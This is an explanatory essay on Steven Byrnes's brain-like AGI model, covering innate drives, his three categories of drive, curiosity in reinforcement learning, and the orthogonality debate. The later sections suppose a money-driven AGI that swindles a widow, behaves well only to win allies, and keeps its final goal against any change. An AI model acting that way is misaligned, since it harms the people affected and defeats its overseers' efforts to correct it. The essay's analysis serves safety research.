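# Arbitrary innate drives in brain-like AI, such as a drive to increase a bank balance

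## The Steering Subsystem and innate drives

An innate drive is a source of reward that a learning system has from the start, such as hunger in humans. Programmers can also give an artificial learner drives that no animal has ever had. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, uses the example of a drive to increase a bank account balance. Such a drive is arbitrary because neither biology nor intelligence requires it. Byrnes places it in the last of three categories of possible drives. Its effect on a capable machine would depend on how rewards, learned knowledge and plans interact. He presents his model of this in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts that he has kept revising into 2026.

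Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A brain-like AGI, which nobody has built, would do this work using algorithms similar to the brain's. Model-based reinforcement learning is a known family of methods, and Byrnes thinks the brain runs a version of it that nobody has yet invented in software. If he is right, the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a slot where the programmers can put any reward function they like.

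### Rewards, values and plans

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner, usually called the agent, acts and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward function is the code that computes the reward. The neuroscientists Chen and Macosko (2026) use the chess program AlphaZero as an example in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. Its reward function checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and the program learns all of its strategy from that reward.

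A reward that arrives only at the end of the game gives the agent little help in choosing earlier moves, so the agent learns a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation onwards. Suppose the program wins eight games in ten from some position and loses the other two. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so a well-trained value function gives that position about 0.6 before any reward arrives. If the estimate is wrong, later games correct it, but they don't change the reward function that the programmers wrote.

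"Model-based" refers to planning. The agent has a model of what leads to what (in chess, the rules for moving pieces) and can use it to try out moves before making one. If one move leads to a position worth 0.6 and another to a position worth 0.1, it plays the first. The agent therefore learns values from rewards, then uses those values in planning to choose its actions. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, but a person has to learn how the world works, and so would a brain-like AGI.

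Byrnes applies these terms to the brain loosely, and he admits that the brain probably wouldn't fit the textbook definitions. For instance, textbooks often assume that reward depends only on the state of the world and the agent's action, but in his account the brain's rewards also depend on what the animal is thinking.

### The two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems by whether each part "learns from scratch". A part learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the organism than chance, and become useful only through learning within the individual's lifetime. A neural network with random initial weights fits this definition, and so, trivially, does a blank flash drive. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, Byrnes assigns the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum to the Learning Subsystem, which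 makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem.

Learning from scratch differs from the old idea of the blank slate because, on Byrnes's account, the genes still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. It can also produce innate behaviour, rather than only behaviour that comes from the environment. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a bird whose brainstem can judge a good song but has no recipe for singing one. The bird learns by trial and error, and as an adult it sings a song that we would rightly call innate. The Steering Subsystem also changes with experience. Mice, for example, have a hypothalamic circuit that makes them more aggressive after they win several fights in a row. Byrnes likens this circuit to a counter in a computer program,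 which is much simpler than a network that adjusts thousands or millions of parameters.

Some of what the Steering Subsystem does involves no learning. When a dark shape expands in the upper part of a mouse's visual field, which often means a bird of prey, a brainstem circuit makes the mouse run. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit has to fire dozens of muscles in order and fit the sequence around breathing. Byrnes compares these functions to what software engineers call business logic, the part of a program that implements specific rules for specific situations, as in tax software.

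The Steering Subsystem's other task is to send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. These signals are his main explanation for why a squirrel and a human acquire such different habits from broadly similar learning algorithms. In his deliberately oversimplified version, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, so the squirrel learns whatever movements and hiding places get nuts into the ground. The human's brainstem rewards high social status, so the human learns whatever earns esteem in their society, which may be hunting in one place and publishing papers in another. Similarly, the same software learning algorithm can become very good at chess or at Go, depending on the reward and the data.

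### Innate drives and explicit goals

An innate drive, also called a primary reward, is a component of the reward function. It differs from an explicit goal such as "I want to get out of debt." Nobody is born with a debt circuit in the hypothalamus. People learn the concept of debt years into life, if at all, and the wish to be rid of it comes from a long interaction between innate drives and what they have learned (for example, that debt goes with shame or with worry about food and shelter). Two people with much the same drives can end up with opposite attitudes to borrowing. Drives also don't correspond exactly to dictionary words. Byrnes uses "altruism-related drive" for whatever circuitry makes people sometimes find altruistic acts motivating in themselves, and that circuitry may have only a complicated relation to the concept of altruism.

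He goes further, arguing that every human motivation, from hunger to the love of justice, comes directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem. He supports this in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) partly with a thought experiment about MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of the game. If its reward function always returned zero, he writes, it would emit random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, just as they have found others for aggression. The MuZero argument is sound for programs of that type, but it can't show whether the human cortex is one, which is part of what his critics dispute. His claim about people therefore depends more on the rodent findings.

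If wants begin in the reward function, they depend on what that function can detect. Byrnes argues that the genome cannot connect a learned concept, such as debt, directly to a reward circuit. Learned concepts are stored in patterns of connections that form during life, so nothing determines in advance which neurons will represent debt, or whether a person will ever learn the concept. The same is true of popularity, grades and soy sauce. Byrnes thinks this is also why the brain needs two visual systems. The visual cortex learns its categories, so a hardwired reaction to birds of prey has to use a separate, mostly innate system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus.

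People do care about popularity, so something must connect learned concepts to the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes proposes a large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one Steering Subsystem signal from the activity of the learned world-model. When someone thinks "I'm going to eat candy right now", the hypothalamus receives a signal that amounts to "sweet taste likely soon", while the concept of candy stays in the cortex.

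A programmer writing reward code faces roughly the same problem as the genome. The code can't simply refer to a concept like "cure Alzheimer's disease", because that concept will at best be unlabelled somewhere inside the trained system and at worst, early in training, won't exist yet. A bank balance is easier in this respect because it is a number, which a program can read without any concept of money.

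### How well supported is the model?

As an account of the brain, it is a hypothesis. An essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details", though the essay's author, who works on AI and neuroscience, finds it persuasive. Byrnes's confidence comes mostly from years of finding that the assumption helps him explain other facts about the brain. That experience gives him a reason to keep going, but it is hard for anyone else to check.

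One of Byrnes's more specific arguments concerns the cerebellum, which holds about 50 billion granule cells, more than half the neurons in the human brain. The genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, so Byrnes finds it hard to believe that it specifies every connection of those cells. If the fine wiring is random, whatever receives the cells' output has to learn what it means.

The best recent support comes from counting cell types. In 2023, several groups published molecular atlases of the whole mouse brain, which showed the greatest variety of neurons in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and neighbouring deep structures. Biologists had expected to find it in the cortex, as the seat of higher thought; one estimate was 1,000 types. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum consist largely of the same few types repeated, with modest local variations. Chen and Macosko describe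 this with a pair of power laws, in which the number of cell types grows as the number of neurons raised to an exponent that is low in the learning regions and much higher in the steering regions. Their explanation is that a general-purpose learning algorithm gains capacity from more copies of the same unit, as an artificial network does from more parameters, while each innate reaction or drive needs its own components.

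That fits Byrnes's division well, but the preprint has not passed peer review. The atlas data are independent of Byrnes, but the interpretation is not, because he inspired the preprint and helped with the writing, according to its acknowledgements. A count of cell types also does not directly test learning from scratch, since a region built from a few repeated types could still carry innate knowledge in how those cells connect.

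Byrnes separates the two subsystems by how they compute, whatever their age, but readers often suspect that they are the "triune brain" renamed. That theory, which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed and he and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s, describes a reptilian brain at the bottom, a limbic system around it, and a rational neocortex that evolved last. Byrnes concedes the resemblance but calls the theory rubbish. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. He thinks both of his subsystems are ancient too, and even the fruit fly has a structure, the mushroom body, that seems to learn from scratch. He also rejects the moral picture that tends to come with the triune brain, in which noble aims come from the neocortex and base urges from the layers below. In his view, compassion needs an innate source as much as lust does.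 This seems an adequate reply to critics of the old theory, since the errors that discredited it concerned evolution and anatomy, and Byrnes does not repeat them.

It is harder to say whether the cortex starts out useless. In the discussion below Byrnes's second post, a reader well versed in neuroscience objected that neurons in the visual cortex already respond selectively to lines at particular angles in animals with their eyelids sutured shut. Byrnes suggests that a learning algorithm might use the waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before the eyes open as practice data. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost any early ability could then count as learned before birth.

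Smell is harder to explain that way. Rodents freeze at or avoid TMT, a single molecule in the odour of a predator, without having to learn that it signals danger. In experiments described in the review *The smell of fear* (2015), using light to block the input from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala weakened the fear reaction, and using light to activate neurons in the front part of the cortical amygdala produced avoidance and freezing much like the reaction to TMT. *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (Howe, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also places the innate appeal or repulsiveness of odours in the cortical amygdala. Yet Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the Learning Subsystem, though he allows for minor exceptions and in 2023 published a post titled *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*. The region may serve both purposes, since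 *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* (2021) gives it a role in innate reactions to odours and a likely role in learned ones.

The hypothalamus also complicates the division, because it may be involved in learning. Its hunger neurons become less active when an animal encounters a cue it has learned to associate with food, and according to *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* (2025), another part of the hypothalamus supports that learning. In *Lateral Hypothalamus as a Motivation-Cognition Interface in the Control of Feeding Behavior*, Petrovich (2018) cautions that earlier studies could not establish whether the region handles the learning, the motivation or the joining of the two.

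Byrnes could respond by classifying the innate smell circuit as part of the Steering Subsystem, though in an unexpected place. That would preserve the idea that something unlearned supplies the rewards, but it would make the anatomy less tidy than he presents it. Too many such reclassifications would turn his hypothesis about the brain into a definition.

The anatomy matters less for artificial systems, because programmers decide which parts of a machine begin untrained. The reader who objected about the visual cortex granted that a program that learned from scratch might well end up functionally similar to a brain. The larger uncertainty is whether anyone will build AGI this way. Byrnes expects that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not become AGI, because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. Many AI researchers disagree, and the Asterisk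 essay acknowledges that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

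## Three kinds of drive and what falls into the third

Anyone who builds a brain-like AGI will have to decide what goes into its Steering Subsystem. Byrnes sorts the possible contents into three categories in *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series (last revised in January 2026). Category A is whatever the Steering Subsystem must do for general intelligence to develop, and his main example is a curiosity drive. Category B is everything else in the Steering Subsystem of a typical human, from social instincts to hunger. Category C is every other possibility, most of them unlike anything in an animal, such as drives to predict stock prices, to invent a better solar cell, to do whatever a human supervisor wants, or to increase a bank account balance.

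A drive belongs to Category A if a general intelligence could not develop without it. Any other drive belongs to Category B if humans have it and Category C if they don't. The test for Category A comes first because humans are generally intelligent and so have every Category A drive by definition. Asking only whether humans have a drive would group curiosity, which is in Category A, with hunger, which is in Category B.

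| Drive | Could a general intelligence develop without it? | Do humans have it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Probably not, at least early in training | Yes | A |
| Attention to human speech | Perhaps not | Yes | A, tentatively |
| Guilt | Yes | Yes, in most people | B |
| Hunger | Yes | Yes | B |
| Fear of spiders | Yes | Yes | B |
| Predicting stock prices | Yes | No | C |
| Inventing a better solar cell | Yes | No | C |
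| Increasing a bank balance (the money drive) | Yes | No | C |

The last three answers about humans concern only innate drives. Plenty of people want money, and some spend their careers on share prices or solar cells, but they acquired these interests through learning, as with debt. In an agent with the money drive, a rising balance produces reward directly.

A drive's category doesn't determine whether it is safe to build. Category C contains drives that humans don't have, whether or not they are prosocial. A drive to do whatever a supervisor wants belongs there because humans have no such circuit, though Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to implement it. Hunger, pain, jealousy and the fear of spiders are neither necessary nor prosocial, but they belong to Category B because humans have them. Byrnes calls Category C "a very big tent" and wouldn't be surprised if it contained drives that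 are very good for safety. Even an improved human drive might count, since compassion stronger than any person has ever felt is, read strictly, not found in humans.

### Which drives to expect in AI

Byrnes expects future AGIs to have drives from Categories A and C by default. He expects Category B drives only if researchers work out exactly how the human ones operate and then persuade developers to install them. He argues that researchers earn publications, jobs and grants by building impressive systems, and that the quickest way to build one is to copy the Learning Subsystem and add whatever Category A drives it needs. Nobody yet knows how the brain implements altruism, and he thinks an AGI would work without it, so developers are likely to put it off. A reward for a higher bank balance, by contrast, is obvious and easy to write. Byrnes bets that any machine-learning researcher forced to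 build a money-making AI by reinforcement learning would write a reward function that involves the bank balance.

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur whose ideas about the brain influenced Byrnes, is less worried. He is trying to copy only the cortex, which has no goals of its own, and he locates greed and self-preservation in the older parts of the brain. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to run a cortex by itself. Developers who leave out the human drives still have to write some reward function, and the safety of the whole machine depends on which one they write.

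A reader of the post asked whether today's language models, which are helpful and docile in most contexts, show that developers already know how to give AI good motives. Byrnes answered that these models differ too much from brain-like AGI to be relevant. His answer is consistent with the rest of his view, but it means that little in current practice could count as evidence against his forecast.

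### Curiosity as an early need

A reinforcement learning agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, illustrate how hard it can be to reach a first reward by chance, using an agent that walks blindly along a cliff. At each of N positions, one action takes the agent a step forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. An agent that acts at random needs on the order of 2<sup>N</sup> steps to reach it once, or about a thousand steps for ten positions and a trillion for forty.

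To earn the first points in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get down a ladder and a rope, go down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to a key. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN, a learning program that explored by making occasional random moves, still scored zero after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). An untrained agent with only the money drive would face much the same problem, since random outputs rarely complete a sale.

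A curiosity drive gives the agent other rewards to learn from in the meantime. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues added a bonus to the game's own score. They took a neural network with random, fixed weights and trained a second network to predict its outputs for each screen. The second network predicts well for screens it has often been trained on and badly for new ones, so its error can serve as a reward for novelty. They reported that this was the first method to beat average human play on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

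Byrnes concludes from results like these that an AGI will need curiosity too, but perhaps only at the beginning, which he calls a bootstrapping issue. Suppose an AGI that already knows a lot about the world is trying to invent a better solar cell. It has learned from experience that seeking new information and surprising results helps with such projects, so it will keep seeking them even if the programmers switch off the curiosity reward. Curiosity is then an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps achieve something else. By the same reasoning, an agent with the money drive would study markets because that knowledge makes money. Once it was competent, its programmers could remove the curiosity drive and let the money drive direct it alone.

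Curiosity also needs direction. An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting reward by watching a screen of random static, because static never becomes predictable. This is known as the noisy-TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents with no reward except curiosity learned to play many Atari games, partly because game designers arrange levels to lead players onward. But learning slowed drastically when the researchers put a noisy TV in a maze. One remedy is to reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's predictions improve, because its predictions of static don't improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a reward of this kind but still calls robust exploration in such conditions an open problem.

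Rewarding progress would not solve the problem that worries Byrnes, which concerns patterns an agent can learn. A purely curious AGI might study the shapes of clouds forever, or internally run Rule 110, a simple program that generates endlessly complicated patterns. It would keep making progress without ever taking an interest in people or technology. He therefore suggests a second Category A drive, to pay attention to things such as human speech, faces or machines. Newborn babies seem to have a brainstem mechanism that forces their attention onto faces and the sounds of speech. A programmer could imitate the speech part with an ordinary classifier that detects human voices.

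He isn't sure that this drive is necessary, and attention to speech sounds in particular can't be, since people born deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. A more general drive to attend to human communication is a better candidate. His other candidate is general help in setting up the Learning Subsystem, for instance by sending particular signals to particular regions, but he calls his paragraph on it unhelpfully vague.

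### Does exploration require a drive?

The experiments show that learners need some way to find rare rewards, but not that it has to be an innate drive, and Byrnes puts a question mark after curiosity in his table. Salimans and Chen did without curiosity. They recorded one successful run through Montezuma's Revenge and started the agent just before the end, where a single jump earned the reward. Once the agent had mastered that, they moved the starting point back a little, and repeated this until it started from the beginning. On the cliff, this method cuts the number of steps from about 2<sup>N</sup> to about N<sup>2</sup>, or from a trillion to 1,600 when there are forty positions. The trained agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the demonstration.

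*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a way to explore games without demonstrations and without training an agent to seek novelty. A program runs many copies of a game in parallel, making random moves in each. It regularly picks the copy with the highest score, using novelty to break ties, and restarts the failed copies from that point. This found high-scoring routes in about a tenth of the game steps that standard curiosity methods need, and ordinary training then turned the routes into a working player. The method only works if the program can return to an earlier state at will. That is easy in a simulation but usually impossible in the physical world, where an agent learning to make money by dealing with real customers couldn't undo a bad sale.

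Prior knowledge can also make exploration easier, though it doesn't remove the problem. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that research on artificial curiosity mostly assumed an agent that starts out ignorant, whereas a language model has absorbed a vast amount of text before it attempts any task. But many methods for training language models by reinforcement still need at least one of the model's attempts to succeed before it can learn anything, according to *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026).

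A brain-like AGI would have less of this help, because by definition most of it learns from scratch. If it learned in the real world, it also couldn't return to earlier states. Curiosity is therefore a reasonable guess for Category A in Byrnes's scenario, though a developer with good demonstrations or a good simulator might not need it.

### Could one reward be enough?

"Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind, challenges the need for Category A more directly. It proposes that intelligence and all its abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence, can be understood as ways of maximising reward. A squirrel that maximises its survival time, for example, needs to perceive and understand its surroundings. By the same argument, an agent with only the money drive would learn to read, negotiate and investigate,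 because each of these helps it make money, and it would need no separate curiosity drive. Category A would then be empty, and curiosity would move to Category B, since humans have it.

The best reply is that exploration is hard, so training won't necessarily discover an ability even if it would earn a lot of reward. The agent on the cliff can maximise its reward only by walking to the end, but random trial takes 2<sup>N</sup> steps to get there. Similarly, a single reward might make intelligence worth having without giving an untrained agent any way to acquire it.

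AlphaZero learned chess from wins and losses alone, which seems to support Silver and his colleagues. But it learned by playing against itself, and Mhammedi and Cohan note that self-play keeps new strategies within reach of the player's current skill. Even a beginner wins some games against another beginner. A bank account doesn't guarantee such early successes. Developers can arrange some by setting easy tasks before hard ones, a technique called curriculum learning, but then the AI is no longer learning from the reward alone.

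Byrnes replied differently in *Reward Is Not Enough*, written the same year. He found the paper ambiguous about what does the learning. If evolution is the learner and reproduction is the reward, the hypothesis is trivially true, because evolution produced human intelligence. If the hypothesis is about learning within one lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false, because brains use several training signals and learn a great deal without any reward.

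One of his examples is a young songbird. If its brain rewards it for singing well, a bad singer will find practice unrewarding and look for food instead, even though it needs more practice than a good singer. Rewarding improvement fails too, because a slow learner would also give up. Birds solve this by sending different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that produces the song receives more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that controls how the bird spends its time receives more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

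Another example is a camper who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If the unpleasant experience retrained his whole brain, he might learn to camp elsewhere, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut or to stop recognising spiders. Byrnes thinks this is why brains don't train perception with the main reward signal. Early stages of sensory processing seem to learn purely from prediction, while some later stages seem to have a separate reward for noticing important things, whether good or bad.

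These examples are good evidence that one reward can't train every part of a brain-like system. They are weaker evidence for a curiosity drive, because learning by prediction belongs to the Learning Subsystem and isn't a drive. Byrnes also acknowledges that Silver and his colleagues might count a system with several kinds of learning as a more sophisticated form of reinforcement learning. If so, he doesn't disagree with them, but he doesn't read their paper that way.

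*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects instead to the assumption that reward is a single number. Animals have many primary objectives, such as food, water, social contact and avoiding pain, which operate on different timescales. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. Although evolution selects only for reproduction, animals did not evolve a single reward for reproducing, which suggests that a single distant reward works poorly for learning within a lifetime. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language use. They mainly dispute that it could produce social intelligence, the fuller uses of human language and the ability to adapt when goals change. They also argue that building AGI on a single number would be dangerous even if it worked.

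Silver and his colleagues may therefore be right about a machine whose designers supply demonstrations, prior knowledge or a series of tasks that gradually get harder. If they are, Category A would shrink or become empty, but the money drive would stay in Category C, because humans would still lack it and intelligence still wouldn't require it. The drive would matter more in practice, because a developer could then reward an agent only for making money, and the agent might become intelligent in pursuit of it.

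### Intelligence without guilt

Byrnes puts guilt, compassion, loyalty and the sense of fairness in Category B, so he has to show that a general intelligence could develop without them. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood themselves, other people, mathematics and technology, and they carried out elaborate plans. He argues that we wouldn't hesitate to call an AI with those abilities an AGI. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and SM, a patient who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence, though their social drives differ widely. He finds it very hard to believe that any aspect of the social instincts is essential to general intelligence, and he isn't sure they even help. He guesses that people with typical social instincts are, if anything, slightly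 underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

The cases don't support so broad a conclusion. Byrnes says that sociopaths keep some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. In a footnote, he suggests that all these groups have the same basic circuitry at different strengths, with some drives so weak that they are effectively absent. Such people are evidence that someone can become intelligent with very little guilt, but not that anyone could do so without social drives, because none of them lacks every one. A child who feels no guilt may still learn to talk partly because attention from adults is rewarding.

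SM's case is even weaker evidence. Byrnes himself places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so losing it removes a learned component that helps the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate their signals, not an innate drive. Autism and schizophrenia also prove little here, since unusual social drives are still social drives.

There is some tension with Category A as well, because a baby's attention to faces and voices looks like a social instinct, yet Byrnes lists attention to people among the things an AGI may need. He could answer that attention doesn't require goodwill. A machine with a speech detector in its reward function might listen closely to people without caring about them at all, which is roughly how he describes sociopaths.

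Sociopaths are still good evidence for a narrower claim, that intelligence can develop with little or no guilt or compassion. This matters for the money drive because Byrnes thinks the desire to behave ethically depends on the social instincts. He imagines telling someone to put pebbles in their ears. When the listener asks why, he answers that their ears have no pebbles in them and really should. However long they talk, he can persuade the listener only by appealing to something the listener already cares about. Sociopaths can correctly answer quiz questions about honour and justice, but the answers don't motivate them. Byrnes expects the same of an AGI without the relevant innate drives. It might behave well to win allies, but it would stop when good behaviour no longer helped it, unless reasoning alone could change what it wants.

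## Whether high intelligence would correct an arbitrary drive

Byrnes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagree with the many people who expect that a machine smarter than any banker would also realize that a bank balance isn't worth caring about for its own sake. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the usual starting point for the debate.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and he means that knowing how intelligent an agent is would in principle rule out almost no final goal it might have. His examples include an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants to calculate the digits of pi forever. By the same reasoning, a highly intelligent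 agent could want only to raise one bank balance.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The blog post *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) points out how much depends on this definition. Skill at finding means doesn't guarantee the wisdom and benevolence we tend to expect from intelligent people. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on this, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. Likewise, an agent devoted to increasing a bank balance might outwit everyone even if it is irrational.

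Bostrom qualifies the thesis with the words "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out the goal of increasing a bank balance, which is simple and which intelligence helps to achieve.

The thesis is only that such an agent is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Readers often take the thesis to mean more. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames the name, because many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". But a claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated would be about the machines people build, and an argument about logical possibility can't support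 it. The thesis would still be true if more intelligent machines tended to have better goals, perhaps because the most capable developers are also the most careful.

The case that someone will build an agent devoted to money therefore needs other evidence, such as the incentives Byrnes describes and the ease of writing the reward. Bostrom also thinks simple goals would be easier to give a machine than human-like values. But his thesis is about goals, and the money drive is part of a reward function. Training with that reward function may produce something other than the goal of making money.

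### Byrnes's argument from motivation

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by asking where wants come from. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he contrasts appeals like the one about pebbles in the ears, which go nowhere, with one that works. If he says that some principle would bring justice to the oppressed, the listener becomes interested, because that idea already appeals to them. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

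1. A chain of "why should I?" questions can motivate an agent only if it ends in something the agent already finds motivating.
2. Whatever an agent finds motivating comes from its innate drives, either directly or through learning.
3. The drives behind people's moral concern are social ones, such as compassion and the sense of fairness.
4. An agent can understand ethics without having those drives.
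5. An agent without them can therefore understand ethics and remain unmoved, however intelligent it is.

Suppose an agent with only the money drive has used a legal trick to take a widow's savings. It may know that people call this cruel, predict their outrage accurately and write a good essay on why they feel it. If someone tells it to return the money, it will see a reason to do so only if that would help its bank balance, so it might pay her back to avoid bad publicity but not for her sake.

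The second premise involves what Byrnes calls "valence", the brain's continuous scoring of its current thought as good or bad. Sometimes an innate drive sets the score directly, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise the brain guesses a score from experience. If opening Twitter often leads to a notification that somebody liked a post, the thought of opening Twitter starts to feel good too. Over a lifetime these scores spread from concept to concept, and can reach concepts only distantly related to the drives that first produced them.

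Much of this comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who separated claims about how the world is from claims about how it ought to be. He also held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. The agent's belief that the widow will suffer won't stop it unless it also wants her not to suffer.

Byrnes adds a neuroscientific account of where desires come from. Hume's philosophical claim about belief and desire could be right even if some desires did not begin in innate drives. One of Byrnes's readers asked whether curiosity might arise from the organisation of the cortex and its neighbours rather than from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes answered that some specific circuit must still connect cortical activity to reward, and that assigning that circuit to one group of regions or the other is a little arbitrary. This answer is reasonable, but it makes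 the second premise partly a matter of definition.

Bostrom's thesis depends less on Hume. He gives three ways it could be true even if some beliefs are enough on their own to motivate people. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override such beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

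### Could the agent see that its goal is pointless?

People sometimes examine their goals and change them. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up. A machine that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking should be able to do the same. It would be odd if such a machine could discover ways of making money that no human had imagined but could never consider whether anything matters more than money.

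In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) grants that a machine could question its goal, but argues that it would use that same goal to judge the alternatives. He imagines a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Changing goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it has. Häggström allows exceptions, such as a threat from a more powerful agent. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants a higher bank balance would judge a change of goal by its effect on the balance.

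The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal all along had been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. This matters in practice because a developer can't use a definition to determine whether a trained machine has such a goal.

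Byrnes's second premise suggests a reply that doesn't assume a fixed goal. A person who reflects on a life of counting sand may have reasons to stop because they are bored or lonely, or because they want other people's respect. An agent with only the money drive would have none of these reasons. It also wouldn't be troubled by the thought that a balance is only a number. That thought bothers people because they mostly want money for what it can buy, but this agent's drive rewards the number itself. Byrnes says something similar about nihilism. Someone who decides that there is no true morality still has both the desire to sit down and the desire to seek justice, so the decision gives them no reason to choose sitting down.

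Byrnes's account also allows more change than Häggström's. People can have conflicting desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants to stop wanting it. When people reflect, they also come to like or dislike certain ways of thinking, which affects the rest of their reflection. Byrnes thinks that moral reflection, unlike mathematical deduction from axioms, may end in different places depending on the path it takes, or go round in circles. He therefore sees no reason why it should lead to a true morality, if there is one.

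By the same reasoning, an agent with the money drive might not go on caring only about money. If its programmers left its curiosity drive switched on, it might come to prefer studying markets to profiting from them. However, as long as it kept learning, each rise in the balance would still bring reward and shift its wants back towards money. Byrnes's argument gives good reason to doubt that reflection would correct the drive in a moral direction, but weaker reason to expect the agent's wants to stay the same.

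Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing an agent's final goal as tracing a path through the space of possible goals while the agent thinks. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If there is one true morality that every intelligent agent must adopt, the path can end in only one place. There might also be a limited number of possible endpoints, in which case developers would need to know which one a machine was heading for.

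### Moral truths that motivate

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. This alone would not make an agent good, because the agent might never discover these truths, or might discover them and not care. Häggström adds two conditions, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what is right and that anyone who learns it is compelled to act on it. He calls the combination of all three the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent agent with the money drive would realise that robbing the widow was wrong and stop, and it would probably give up money as its final goal.

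Müller and Cannon cite Immanuel Kant, who held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. A defender of this view can say that someone who feels no motivation to act on the claim "cruelty is wrong" has not fully understood it. A sociopath who passes a quiz about ethics may resemble a colour-blind driver who knows that the top traffic light means stop but has never seen red.

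The objection challenges Byrnes's fourth premise, that an agent can understand ethics without the drives behind moral concern. It also challenges his second, since a moral truth would be a source of motivation other than a drive. Byrnes takes no position on whether moral truths exist, but his argument requires that knowing them doesn't by itself motivate an agent. His evidence from sociopaths can't settle this, because a moral realist will say that sociopaths lack real moral knowledge.

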